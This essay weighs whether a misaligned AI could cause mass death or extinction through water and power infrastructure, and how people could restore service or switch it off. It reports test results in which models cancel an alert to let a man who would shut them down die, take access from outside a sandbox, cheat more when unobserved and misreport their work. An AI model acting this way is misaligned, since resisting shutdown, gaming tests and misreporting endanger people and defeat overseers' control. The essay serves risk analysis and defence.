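Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks people with such fears confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American in 2019 that humans evolved a drive to survive and compete because ancestors who lacked it left fewer descendants. AI systems have no such history, they argued, so making one more intelligent does not make it any more driven to survive.

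MIRI's argument doesn't assume that an AI has a survival drive, so this objection works against films about vengeful robots but not against MIRI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. The evolutionary point may also weaken over time. If utilities keep the software that is hardest to replace, as Hendrycks' comparison with natural selection suggests they might, software would face something like the selection pressure our ancestors faced.

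LeCun's stronger reply is that designers choose an AI's objectives, and they would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. They could give the coffee robot a second objective, stopping whenever a person tells it to, and make it outweigh fetching the coffee. This would make *c* in the inequality above so large that resisting is never worthwhile.

The main disagreement is whether anyone can install such a limit and be sure that it holds. MIRI thinks this isn't possible with current methods, partly because developers understand so little about how their models work internally. Training rewards behavior, and a system can learn to behave as its trainers want while pursuing a goal only loosely related to theirs. MIRI compares this to human evolution, which selected for having descendants and produced a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a reliable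 guide to good food until people invented junk food. LeCun expects engineers to solve such problems the way they solved those of jet engines, by building the systems, finding the faults and improving the design.

MIRI answers that nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. But with infrastructure, LeCun's engineers would have some smaller failures to learn from. An AI that misused one town's pumps would warn everyone else, and regulators could respond as they did when they grounded Boeing's aircraft. The warning would come too late only if the AI behaved well until it controlled enough pumps to cause mass death. MIRI thinks a superintelligence would do that, since even fairly unintelligent humans can lie low until they have an opportunity.

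### Why a blackout is an odd weapon for an AI

Even an AI with a strong reason to get rid of people might not do it by cutting off their water and power. Most people would survive the first days and spend them trying to regain control of the equipment. The AI's own data centers would need electricity, and many would need water for cooling. The shutoff would also kill power station workers the AI might still need.

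MIRI expects a superintelligence to prioritize very small machines or engineered microorganisms, because these could carry out attacks far faster than anything built on a human scale. So MIRI's argument, even if entirely right, supports the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would kill people somehow, but gives only modest support to the claim that it would use infrastructure such as a waterworks to do so.

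Infrastructure may matter more as protection for the AI. MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively. A city that would lose its water if it switched the AI off has a strong reason to leave it on. MIRI thinks people could still keep critical infrastructure from becoming dependent on AI, though time may be running out.

### People in the way of something else

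Side effects are easier to connect with infrastructure, because an AI that needs electricity or land would be taking resources that people need to live. Suppose an AI manages a regional grid and also has an open-ended goal that requires computing. When the grid runs short of power during a hard frost, the AI disconnects homes before data centers, without regard for whether anyone freezes. In Texas in 2021, a few days of power cuts in freezing weather led to deaths.

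A few days without power would not cause mass death. The AI would have to keep taking the power while people complained and died, and this persistence distinguishes a misaligned goal from carelessness. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, separates AI that aims for the wrong state of the world from AI that does incidental or accidental damage, and treats the first as much more dangerous. If operators reconnected the homes, a careless program would leave them connected, but a system seeking more computing would find another way to disconnect them.

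Government policies have killed huge numbers of people as a side effect. In the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, officials exaggerated their harvests, and the state took grain according to the exaggerated figures and kept exporting it while peasants starved. Historians estimate that tens of millions died. The leaders were pursuing rapid industrialization, not trying to starve the countryside. The famine makes it plausible that an AI in charge of food could kill millions while pursuing another goal. But the famine also required a state with enough control to collect grain across an entire country, and one that punished many of the people who reported the truth.

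### Errors in many places at once

An AI can cause harm by mistake, without having a bad goal, if it believes something false or chooses a bad action. In the chlorine example, a manufacturer changes the units its sensor reports in, the model treats the new readings as if they were in the old units, and hundreds of towns get too little chlorine on the same day.

Still, such an error would be unlikely to cause mass death. Routine laboratory tests would probably reveal the low dose within days, and waterborne disease takes time to spread. People could boil their water in the meantime. The towns could return to a fixed dose, and the model would do nothing to prevent it. An error would be much worse if it destroyed equipment, because correcting the software would not repair a ruined pump. It would also be worse if it were hidden, for example because the model recorded the intended dose instead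 of the actual one.

Some failures fall between error and misalignment. Anthropic monitored its model Claude Mythos 5.1 and found troubling actions, some involving disabled checks, in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored. The model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own, and Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions. These findings are more reassuring about the risk that a model would pursue its own goals than about the risk that it would run pumps unsafely. Human operators also silence alarms to finish a job, and many industrial accidents have begun that way. A model that gave a million commands a day could take such actions up to a hundred times a day without exceeding Anthropic's figure. Commands to a pump may be much simpler than the work Anthropic monitored, so the real rate could be far lower.

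### When a person supplies the plan

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI becomes dangerous when it combines great skill at tasks that bring power, the ability to make and carry out plans, and an accurate picture of what gaining power would achieve. People working with an AI could supply some of these. For example, an intelligence agency might have an AI that never sets itself a goal but is superb at breaking into networks and does work that would have taken a thousand specialists. The agency's officers could supply the planning and the understanding of power by choosing the target, deciding when to strike and working out how the enemy will respond.

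Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, is a precedent that did not involve AI. It could damage machinery on its own once it was inside the plant, but people had spent years choosing the target and studying the equipment. If AI could do most of that work, more governments could attempt such an operation, and a catastrophe of this kind could happen well before any AI could plan one itself.

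In this case the agency lies with a human rather than the AI, and powerful tools have always been dangerous in the wrong hands. But whether a human or an AI directs the attacks matters for prevention. Police and spies can look for people who are recruiting, communicating and moving money, whereas planning inside an AI leaves fewer such traces. A few officers can also direct only so many attacks at once, which makes it hard to keep thousands of sites out of service. They can escape that limit by handing planning over to the AI, but the more they hand over, the closer they come to the autonomous case.

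The motive has precedent, since armies have long cut off food and water to kill or subdue a population. In the Second World War, the German army deliberately restricted what reached Leningrad, a city of roughly two and a half million, and killed about 800,000 civilians or more, mostly through hunger. The siege took an army more than two years. An AI that could keep a city's pumps and power stations shut down might have part of the same effect without an army, but it couldn't stop trucks from bringing in water and food.

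Making a model better at following its user's intentions would not help here, because the user intends the harm. Protection has to come from the model's own refusals, filters around it, or limits on who may use it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but organizations have to apply for Mythos. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that filters on Fable block requests such as writing attack code, and a different model answers instead. In early testing, the new version blocked about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests than the previous one. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as strong, which would mean most of the requests it stopped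 blocking were harmless. An attacker who obtained the model without the filters would face only whatever refusals Anthropic had trained into it.

### The man in the server room

The closest test of an AI with power over life support, in the narrow sense, is a simulation that Anthropic ran in 2025. According to a commentary by LawAI, an institute that works on law and AI, a fictional company had put an AI model in charge of its emergency alerts, and the model could cancel any alert it considered unimportant. An executive named Kyle became trapped in a server room where the oxygen was quickly running out. This triggered an automatic call to the emergency services, which had to pass through the model. The programmer Simon Willison adds that the temperature in the room was also lethal and that Kyle was in charge of shutting the model down.

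The model had a tool for canceling the call. Most of the models that Anthropic tested used it.

This comes closer to premise 3 than anything else in the evidence. The company had delegated the alerts to the model, so it did not have to hack anything. It had a reason to get rid of Kyle, as in MIRI's argument, and it would have killed him by withholding a service, much as an AI in charge of a grid might. The behavior was not limited to this one unusual scenario, since in another of Anthropic's scenarios a model that perceived a threat leaked company information.

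Critics object that the scenario left the models few alternatives. Willison calls it "particularly contrived". Real employees who are about to lose their jobs can appeal, negotiate or look for other work, and an AI at a real company might be able to write to another manager. The scenario presented the threat, the trapped man and the cancel button together. Language models learn from a great deal of fiction, where objects introduced early tend to be used later, so some of them may have been continuing a story rather than protecting themselves.

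The objection is a fair reason not to read the results as a forecast of how often an AI would let someone die in an ordinary office. But the model could easily have done nothing, and then the call would have gone through and Kyle would have had a chance of rescue. A model that treats a man's death as a plot point is also a bad choice for handling emergency calls, whatever its reasons.

LawAI's better-supported claim is that a conflict between the model's goal and the user's can be enough to produce subterfuge, even in models that are not very goal-oriented. Its broader conclusion, that there is almost nothing today's models would refuse to do to protect themselves or reach their goals, is too strong. Some models did not interfere with the alert, and a single extreme scenario cannot show that a model would do anything.

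Mass death would also require such a choice on a much larger scale, and a model that cancels one alert might still refuse to cut off service to a million people. But an AI that runs a utility may never face a decision that looks like killing a million people. It might instead make a long series of small decisions, each about a single alert or district, and the experiment suggests that some models of 2025 would have got some of those badly wrong.

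### Newer models and suspected tests

The models in that experiment are now several generations old. Anthropic has since tested newer ones in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, that it had deliberately weakened so that a model could get out. Pogorelec reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent, and the older Mythos 5 in 39 percent. The test measures whether a model takes access that nobody gave it. This is much less serious than letting a man suffocate, but it is one of the intermediate steps that Bostrom and MIRI predict. The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent suggests that developers can train much of this behavior away, which supports LeCun's position.

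Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict. A model might behave well in a test because it has learned to stay within its limits or because it has recognized the test, and the score doesn't show which.

A small experiment suggests that Fable 5.2 behaves very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, peralice (2026) describes giving the model a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable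 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. In some other runs, Fable 5.2's description of its solution gave slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. A control system at a waterworks that did the same could report a safe chlorine dose while giving a different one.

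Some arithmetic shows how much suspicion could hide. Suppose a model recognizes a share *t* of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves in a share *m* of all tests, then its rate of misbehavior in the tests it doesn't recognize is

m ÷ (1 − t).

For the 3.1 percent sandbox result, the hidden rate depends heavily on *t*. If the model recognized 43 percent of the scenarios, the hidden rate would be about 5 percent, still a great improvement on Mythos 5. If it recognized 90 percent, the hidden rate would be 31 percent, and most of the improvement might not be real.

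The 43 percent comes from a different set of tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. The share may have been different in the sandbox. According to cheema, Anthropic measures how often the model treats a situation as a test but gives little or no estimate of how much its behavior changes as a result, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, outsiders can't tell whether 5 percent or 31 percent is closer to the truth.

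Anthropic rates the risk of harmful high-stakes behavior from Mythos 5.2 as low, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, before Mythos 5.2 came out. One limitation the report listed was that models might recognize tests more often than the company believed.

An AI that suspects it is being tested can also be dangerous if it treats a real emergency as a drill. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. Anthropic had meant to test their hacking skills in a simulation, and the models had been told that it was an exercise with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake left them online. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and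 found no other cases as serious. After thousands of simulated emergencies, a model running a waterworks might likewise take a genuine flood alarm for a drill and ignore it, or try something with the pumps that it would never risk if it believed the town was real.

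## Whether people could take control back in time

Premise 4 is that people could not take control back in time to prevent mass death. Whether they could depends on how long people can survive without a service and how long they need to restore it. Survival time varies with the person and the service. A patient on a home ventilator may have hours, a town with a full water tower may have water for a day or two, and most people could live for weeks on very little food. A recovery that comes too late for some people can still save most of the others.

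People can sometimes restore a hacked water system before the stored water runs out. In late July 2026, hackers disrupted water towers and treatment plants in more than 30 Minnesota communities, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). In one of them, the small town of Braham, the well that fills the water tower stopped working properly. Workers cut off the affected system, loaded a backup and had the plant running again an hour and a half later, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. The town's tower usually holds two days' drinking water, so the repair could have taken about thirty times as long before the taps ran dry.

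### Disconnecting and working by hand

The quickest response to an intruder is to disconnect the equipment from the network. In Plymouth, Minnesota, officials found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. They took the controllers off the cellular network and ran the equipment by hand.

Alec Davison, an analyst at the water industry's information-sharing center, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the attackers had changed passwords to lock operators out. But a new password does not stop a worker from using a hand switch. Some utilities lost pressure, had flooding or told residents to boil their water. According to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, officials reported no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe.

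Attackers had tried much harder to prevent a recovery in Ukraine on December 23, 2015, when they cut off about 225,000 customers of three electricity companies. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes how operators saw their cursors move across the screen and open substation breakers. The attackers also overwrote the software in the devices that carried commands to the breakers, so the operators could not close the breakers remotely. The attackers wiped computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and tied up one company's call center for three hours with fake calls.

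All this delayed the companies by only a few hours. They took their control systems offline, sent engineers to more than 50 substations to work the equipment by hand, and restored power within six hours. Switching to manual control also cut the infected computers off from the grid, as Insurance Journal (2016) reported, so the attackers could not use them to open the breakers again. More than two months later, engineers were still running the substations by hand.

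Manual work can keep a large company running for weeks. In March 2019, ransomware locked files on thousands of computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum producer with 35,000 employees. According to Microsoft's *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, staff worked with pen and paper, and retired employees who knew the old paper system came back to help. Norsk Hydro (2020) reports that four of its five business areas produced at close to normal levels, although the manual work was laborious.

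The fifth area, which makes components to order, did much worse. It was running at half its capacity a few days after the attack, according to Reuters' *Hydro products unit running at 50 percent after cyber attack* (2019). More than three weeks after the attack, Norsk Hydro reported that it was running at 85 to 90 percent, still with many workarounds.

Manual work was easier at Norsk Hydro because the ransomware did not directly attack the controllers on its machines. The same was true at Romania's national water agency, where an attack in December 2025 disabled about 1,000 office systems. Hackread's *Ransomware Hits Romanian Water Authority, 1000 Systems Knocked Offline* describes staff running dams and flood defenses by hand, coordinating by radio and telephone. The Ukrainian case is better evidence of what happens when an attacker reaches the equipment, but it covers a single evening.

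### Restarting a grid from nothing

The Ukrainian engineers only had to reconnect customers to a grid that was still running. If the whole grid has shut down, closing breakers does not restore power. Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls, so they cannot restart without outside power. In what engineers call a black start, operators begin with the few stations that can, often hydroelectric plants with a battery or small diesel generator.

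The first station powers a short stretch of line, then a second station and some customers, forming a small separate grid called an island. Operators have to match supply to demand at every step, or protective devices disconnect the station and the work begins again. The operators then bring several islands to the same frequency and join them. If a neighboring country still has power, they can skip some of these steps by drawing electricity across the border.

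Spain and Portugal used both methods after their grids collapsed at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reports that a first substation had power from France ten minutes later. Portugal had no such help at first and restarted from two of its own power stations, according to *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

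Portugal reconnected to Spain at 6:36 p.m. and finished restoring its grid at 12:22 a.m. Red Eléctrica had power at every Spanish transmission substation by 4 a.m. By 7 a.m., eighteen and a half hours after the collapse, it had restored 99.95 percent of demand.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the official investigation, reports that during the restart, black starts failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other areas, which had to wait for electricity from neighboring zones. Voice communications failed at power stations and local grid companies. Renewable generation that operators could not control made it hard to keep some electrical islands stable. The investigators recommended realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of backup communications that do not rely on public networks.

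The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal showed a limit to manual operation. Spain's operators manually switch shunt reactors, which lower excessive voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) found that about 58 percent of this capacity was connected just before the collapse and that the operators had no time to connect the rest. The grid failed in less than 90 seconds, and the investigators now want the reactors to switch automatically. People can restart a grid by hand over a day, but they cannot always act fast enough to keep one from collapsing. Utilities therefore have a good reason to automate equipment that an attacker would want to control.

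Spain and Portugal recovered within a day, which is strong evidence that a grid can be restarted after it collapses. But they had advantages that the victims of an AI attack might lack. Automatic protection had disconnected most of the equipment before the high voltage could wreck it, and France and Morocco still had electricity to send. Nobody was trying to stop the operators, either. The chair of ENTSO-E's board said that nothing in the findings pointed to a cyberattack, according to The Sun (Malaysia).

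### If transformers or staff are missing

Replacing broken equipment can take far longer than restarting equipment that was shut down. In Ukraine the attackers destroyed communication devices small enough for a utility to store spares easily. But a large transformer, which changes the voltage between long-distance lines and regional networks, can weigh hundreds of tons. Manufacturers build most large transformers to order, and in recent years utilities have often waited two years or more for one.

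The official finding about a coast-to-coast blackout of the United States concerned the loss of nine critical substations, each of which can hold several large transformers. The blackout would probably end before new transformers arrived. Losing the substations would trigger a cascade like the one in Spain, but most of the grid would still be intact afterward, and operators could try to restart it without them.

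The grid would be weaker, and some areas might have to ration electricity for months. For attacks like Ukraine's, SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) recommends that operators prepare to run the system as islands if they cannot replace equipment quickly. SANS trains security specialists, and E-ISAC shares threat information among North American electricity companies. To black out the whole country for a year, an attacker would probably have to destroy far more than nine substations or keep operators from restarting the rest of the grid.

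Skilled staff are just as hard to replace. The Ukrainian companies had engineers who could go to a substation and operate it by hand, and Norsk Hydro had retired employees who remembered the paper forms. A utility that had let software run its equipment for twenty years might have neither. Any skilled staff who remained might be ill, cut off by snow or busy looking after their own families.

| Means of recovery | Approximate time | Without large transformers | Without skilled staff |
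|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting networks | Minutes to hours | Still works | Works if somebody knows what to unplug |
| Running equipment by hand | Hours | Works only with another source of power | Fails |
| Local generators and stores | Ready almost at once, last hours to days | Work until the fuel or water runs out | Work until something breaks |
| Restarting a grid | Under a day in Spain and Portugal | Fails in areas with no other route for power | Fails |
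| Replacing equipment | Days for small parts, often years for large transformers | Becomes the slowest step | Fails |

Backup generators and stored supplies give people more time to restore a service. A hospital with three days of diesel can run for three days without the grid. After that it depends on fuel deliveries, and filling stations also need electricity to pump fuel.

### An attacker who does not stop

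In each of these cases the attack ended, or there was no attacker. Recovery is harder if someone keeps disabling equipment while crews repair it. Suppose *N* sites are out of service, crews restore *c* sites a day, and the attacker disables *a* restored sites a day. If these rates stay constant, full recovery takes

N ÷ (c − a)

days, as long as *c* is larger than *a*. With 1,000 sites out and crews restoring 200 a day, an attack that is over takes five days to repair. If the attacker disables 150 sites a day, it takes 20 days. If *a* reaches *c*, the crews never finish.

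An attack everywhere at once makes this worse by reducing *c*. Utilities normally send crews and spare parts to neighbors in trouble, but they will keep both at home if they are under attack too. In the example, losing outside crews who did a fifth of the repairs would cut *c* from 200 to 160 and lengthen recovery from 20 days to 100, which is longer than the average outage in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria. The numbers are invented, but they show how a modest loss of help can greatly delay recovery when repairs barely outpace the attack. A wide attack would also leave the region without a neighbor that still has power, as Spain had in France.

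An AI could probably keep up such an attack better than people, because it needs no sleep and can work on many sites at once. It might also adapt. SANS and E-ISAC warned that a future attacker might change methods to defeat the defenders' plans. The 2015 attackers had already varied their tactics among the three companies. Patrick Miller, a utility security specialist, praised the Ukrainian response but told Archer Security Group that a prolonged attack on more of the transmission system "could have been a different story."

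Manual operation is the best defense against a persistent attacker. Once engineers were working the Ukrainian breakers by hand, *a* fell to zero for those substations, because the attackers could no longer send them commands. But manual operation takes many workers. Three Ukrainian companies could find enough people for about fifty substations, but the United States has tens of thousands, and operators run many of them remotely with nobody on site. Utility workers nationwide would have to choose which ones to run by hand, probably starting with those that supply hospitals and waterworks.

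People could probably recover within days or weeks from an attack that only switched equipment off, even across a large country, as long as they still had staff who could run the equipment by hand. They might not recover in time if the attacker had wrecked large equipment across the whole country, or if staff had lost those skills. Premise 4 therefore depends heavily on how much utilities have delegated to AI and on the hardest part of premise 2, which is physical damage at many sites.

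### Whether there would be an off switch

If an AI is causing the outage, people could also try to switch it off. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, argued against relying on this in the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). He said he used to make the point with the example of a robot that fetches coffee, which has a reason to resist being switched off.

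By 2023 he thought a simpler argument was enough. Companies whose stock prices depended on AI were building it deep into infrastructure, and hobbyists around the world were running open models on their own hardware, so "there will be no shut-off button." He added that people might not notice anything was wrong.

Taken literally, the prediction has been wrong so far. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. But this was an easy case. There is no report that the models resisted, the government knew which company to order, and no city is known to have needed either model to keep its water running. Leahy's claim combines obstacles that could arise separately: the AI might resist, copies of it might be running elsewhere, or people might be unable to do without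 its service.

A common reply is that people can cut the electricity, cooling and network connections that an AI's data centers need. This can work even if the AI resists, because software that ignores a shutdown command still cannot close a breaker that a worker has opened and locked by hand. Cutting the network connection stops the AI from sending commands outside the data center, and is usually the least disruptive option because it is easy to reverse. Without cooling, the chips soon overheat and shut down. To cut the power, people must also stop the backup generators.

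Shutting down a single data center to stop the AI would also shut down whatever else runs there, which may include a hospital's records or a bank's payments. Cutting power to an entire region would be far worse. Large data centers usually have generators and most homes don't, so people would lose heat and water before the AI's computers shut down.

Copies of the AI are a bigger problem for this reply. People would have to find every data center running one, including those in countries whose governments refused to help. The most capable models need specialized chips, which limits where to look, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Shutting down all large data centers would stop most copies but cause enormous disruption. It would also cut repair crews off from communications and records they need. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal, the loss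 of some voice links slowed the restart of the grid.

However, a utility can disconnect its own pumps, as Plymouth did, without finding the copies, and those running elsewhere then no longer affect the pumps. This is better than shutting down data centers, at least where the AI broke in, but it works only if the utility can run the pumps without the AI.

So dependence is the hardest part of Leahy's argument to answer. Suppose a town has delegated its waterworks to an AI and its tower holds two days' water. If the staff can take over by hand within a day, the town can switch the AI off whenever it likes. If they would need three months to learn the plant and refit the controls, switching the AI off would leave the town without water once the tower was empty. The town might then sensibly keep a system it no longer trusts, even if the AI doesn't resist and the off switch works.

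People sometimes accept large losses to stop a danger they don't yet understand. Norsk Hydro shut down its network before it knew what had attacked it, and the incident eventually cost the company about $71 million. But the company was risking money, and it could still make aluminum by hand. Axios notes that users keep wanting to give AI agents more access because access makes them more useful, and the same pressure could slowly leave a utility unable to manage without them. A water utility can check for this by switching the software off on a quiet day, when its tower is full, and timing how long staff take to get the pumps running by hand.

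## Whether mass death would become extinction

An AI that kept essential services off across much of the world could kill a huge number of people without coming close to causing human extinction. Extinction would also require premise 5 to be true, meaning that nobody would survive and the AI could keep operating without people. Cutting off electricity and water is unlikely to kill everyone, because many people already live with little of either.

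### Who would be left

In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined whether a collapse of civilization would lead to human extinction within about a generation. She defined collapse as nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transportation, communications and government stopping at once for more than six months, which is far worse than any real outage so far.

In her mildest case, something like a pandemic has killed half the world's people but left roads, buildings and the climate intact. The survivors live on what they find in shops, warehouses and rivers, and fight over it. Those who survive the fighting have one to ten years of leftover supplies to live on while they learn to grow food.

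Many survivors would already know how to grow food. Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, who grow food mainly for their own households. If half of them died and only a tenth of the rest still had the land and tools they needed, at least 50 million people could feed themselves without a power grid.

Rodriguez expects several tens of millions of people to survive indefinitely if the services never return. This estimate is reassuring only about extinction, since it implies that roughly 99 percent of the people alive today would die.

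The survivors would probably live in scattered groups, which helps the species even if it is hard on each group. Rodriguez estimates that 100 to 1,000 people are enough to repopulate the Earth. Suppose *N* survivors live in groups of *g* people, and each group has the same chance *w* of dying out, whatever happens to the others. The chance that every group dies out is then

w^(N/g).

If 8 million survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If they lived in eight groups of a million, with the same chance of each group dying out, it would be 92 percent. But that figure is plausible only if a group of a million people would almost certainly die out, which Rodriguez doesn't believe.

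The Franklin expedition, which she cites, is evidence against her optimism. More than a hundred trained and well-supplied explorers died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting techniques of the Inuit who lived there. Office workers from Chicago might do no better on a farm. Her numbers are also rough, because her research on life without food, water and power systems took five to ten hours and relied on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews. Still, they leave a wide margin, since she guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, and 50 million survivors is about 600 times the higher figure.

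History also supports her main point. Epidemics killed 90 percent of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived, according to an estimate cited in ÓhÉigeartaigh's research review, *Extinction of the human species*, but the survivors' descendants still live there.

The assumption that each group's fate is independent suits local hazards such as drought, but an intelligent enemy would undermine it. An AI that hunted down one group could use what it learned to hunt the next, and a poisoned atmosphere would reach every group. If all 800 groups shared a single fate, the chance of extinction in the example would be 99 percent instead of 1 in 3,000. To turn a worldwide blackout into extinction, an AI would therefore have to pursue the survivors, use a second weapon, or make the environment uninhabitable.

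To hunt down survivors, an AI would need aircraft or drones, fuel and spare parts for years, and if it had wrecked the grid, it might also have wrecked the factories that make them. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* concedes that an AI might leave remote groups alone because they would pose no threat, at least until they began to rebuild.

### RAND's study of three weapons

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) examines whether other weapons could cause human extinction, which a blackout cannot. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, set out to disprove their hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether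 an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. People live in too many places for the explosions to hit them all. The fires would put up less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Such a war could still kill far more people than any blackout has. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, though another team of modelers expects less soot and a milder effect on the climate.

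Disease came closer to causing human extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, which is more than enough to repopulate the planet. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100 percent lethality, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them or kill them another way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as concluding that the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

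Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" that might refute the team's own hypothesis, but says AI's role in causing it is unclear.

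An AI would find it very hard to hide this. In 2018, scientists noticed from air samples that someone was breaking the ban on an ozone-destroying gas, though the extra emissions were only about 13,000 tons a year. A few hundred megatons is more than 10,000 times as much. The AI could store the gas and release it all at once, which would keep it out of air samples until then, but it would have to hide a stockpile that size.

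From these scenarios the team drew four requirements. To cause extinction, an AI would need:

1. an aim to cause extinction
2. control of key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
4. the ability to keep running without people, because it would have to go on acting after society had collapsed

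RAND concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail to cause extinction. It considered extinction immensely difficult to cause, but not impossible. Vermeer thinks someone might create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The second requirement would give an AI a reason to keep essential services working for most of its plan, and people might notice nothing wrong with them. To make pathogens or greenhouse gases, the AI would need laboratories, chemical plants and the electricity that runs them. Shutting down the grid in the first week would stop its own production.

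A blackout could be more useful to an AI after another attack has begun. RAND points out that a pathogen would not need to be so lethal if the AI also fired nuclear weapons at surviving population centers, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. Losing electricity during an epidemic would stop vaccine factories, empty hospital pharmacies and leave health officials unable to warn anyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks disease is most plausible as a cause of extinction when combined with other factors. A blackout is therefore more plausible as a contributor to extinction than as the only cause, but this scenario requires the AI to have another weapon that could kill nearly everyone.

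### Marcus's complaint and a reply to RAND

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people who predict extinction skip the kind of work RAND did. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over the world and nobody managed to unplug it, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every last person. He has never seen anyone who predicts extinction explain this with any sophistication. He thinks they underestimate people and know nothing about how war works.

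Marcus is right that the step to extinction needs its own argument, and RAND's study shows how hard that argument is to make. But RAND, which began as skeptical as he is, could not rule out extinction by disease and found one method it thought would work if carried out. Marcus also concedes more than his title suggests. He expects superintelligence eventually, and in another post, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he says he disagrees with Coxon about timing. When he calls Coxon's account "plausible" in that post, he means what it reveals about the thinking inside the two companies, not the prediction of extinction.

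*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, disputes RAND's method. It argues that conquerors rarely kill everyone. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The paper argues that an AI could likewise take control after killing a tiny fraction of the population. Once nobody could resist, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

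This argument applies well to infrastructure. An AI that had blacked out one city in winter might not need to black out a second, because other governments would know that the same could happen to them if they refused its demands.

The Dutch example is weaker than it looks, because the Dutch army had already been losing for four days when the bombs fell, and the occupation ended five years later. A commenter also objected that the post changes the question, since RAND had deliberately chosen to study ways of killing everyone. The reply was that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill another, and that an AI would be in no hurry.

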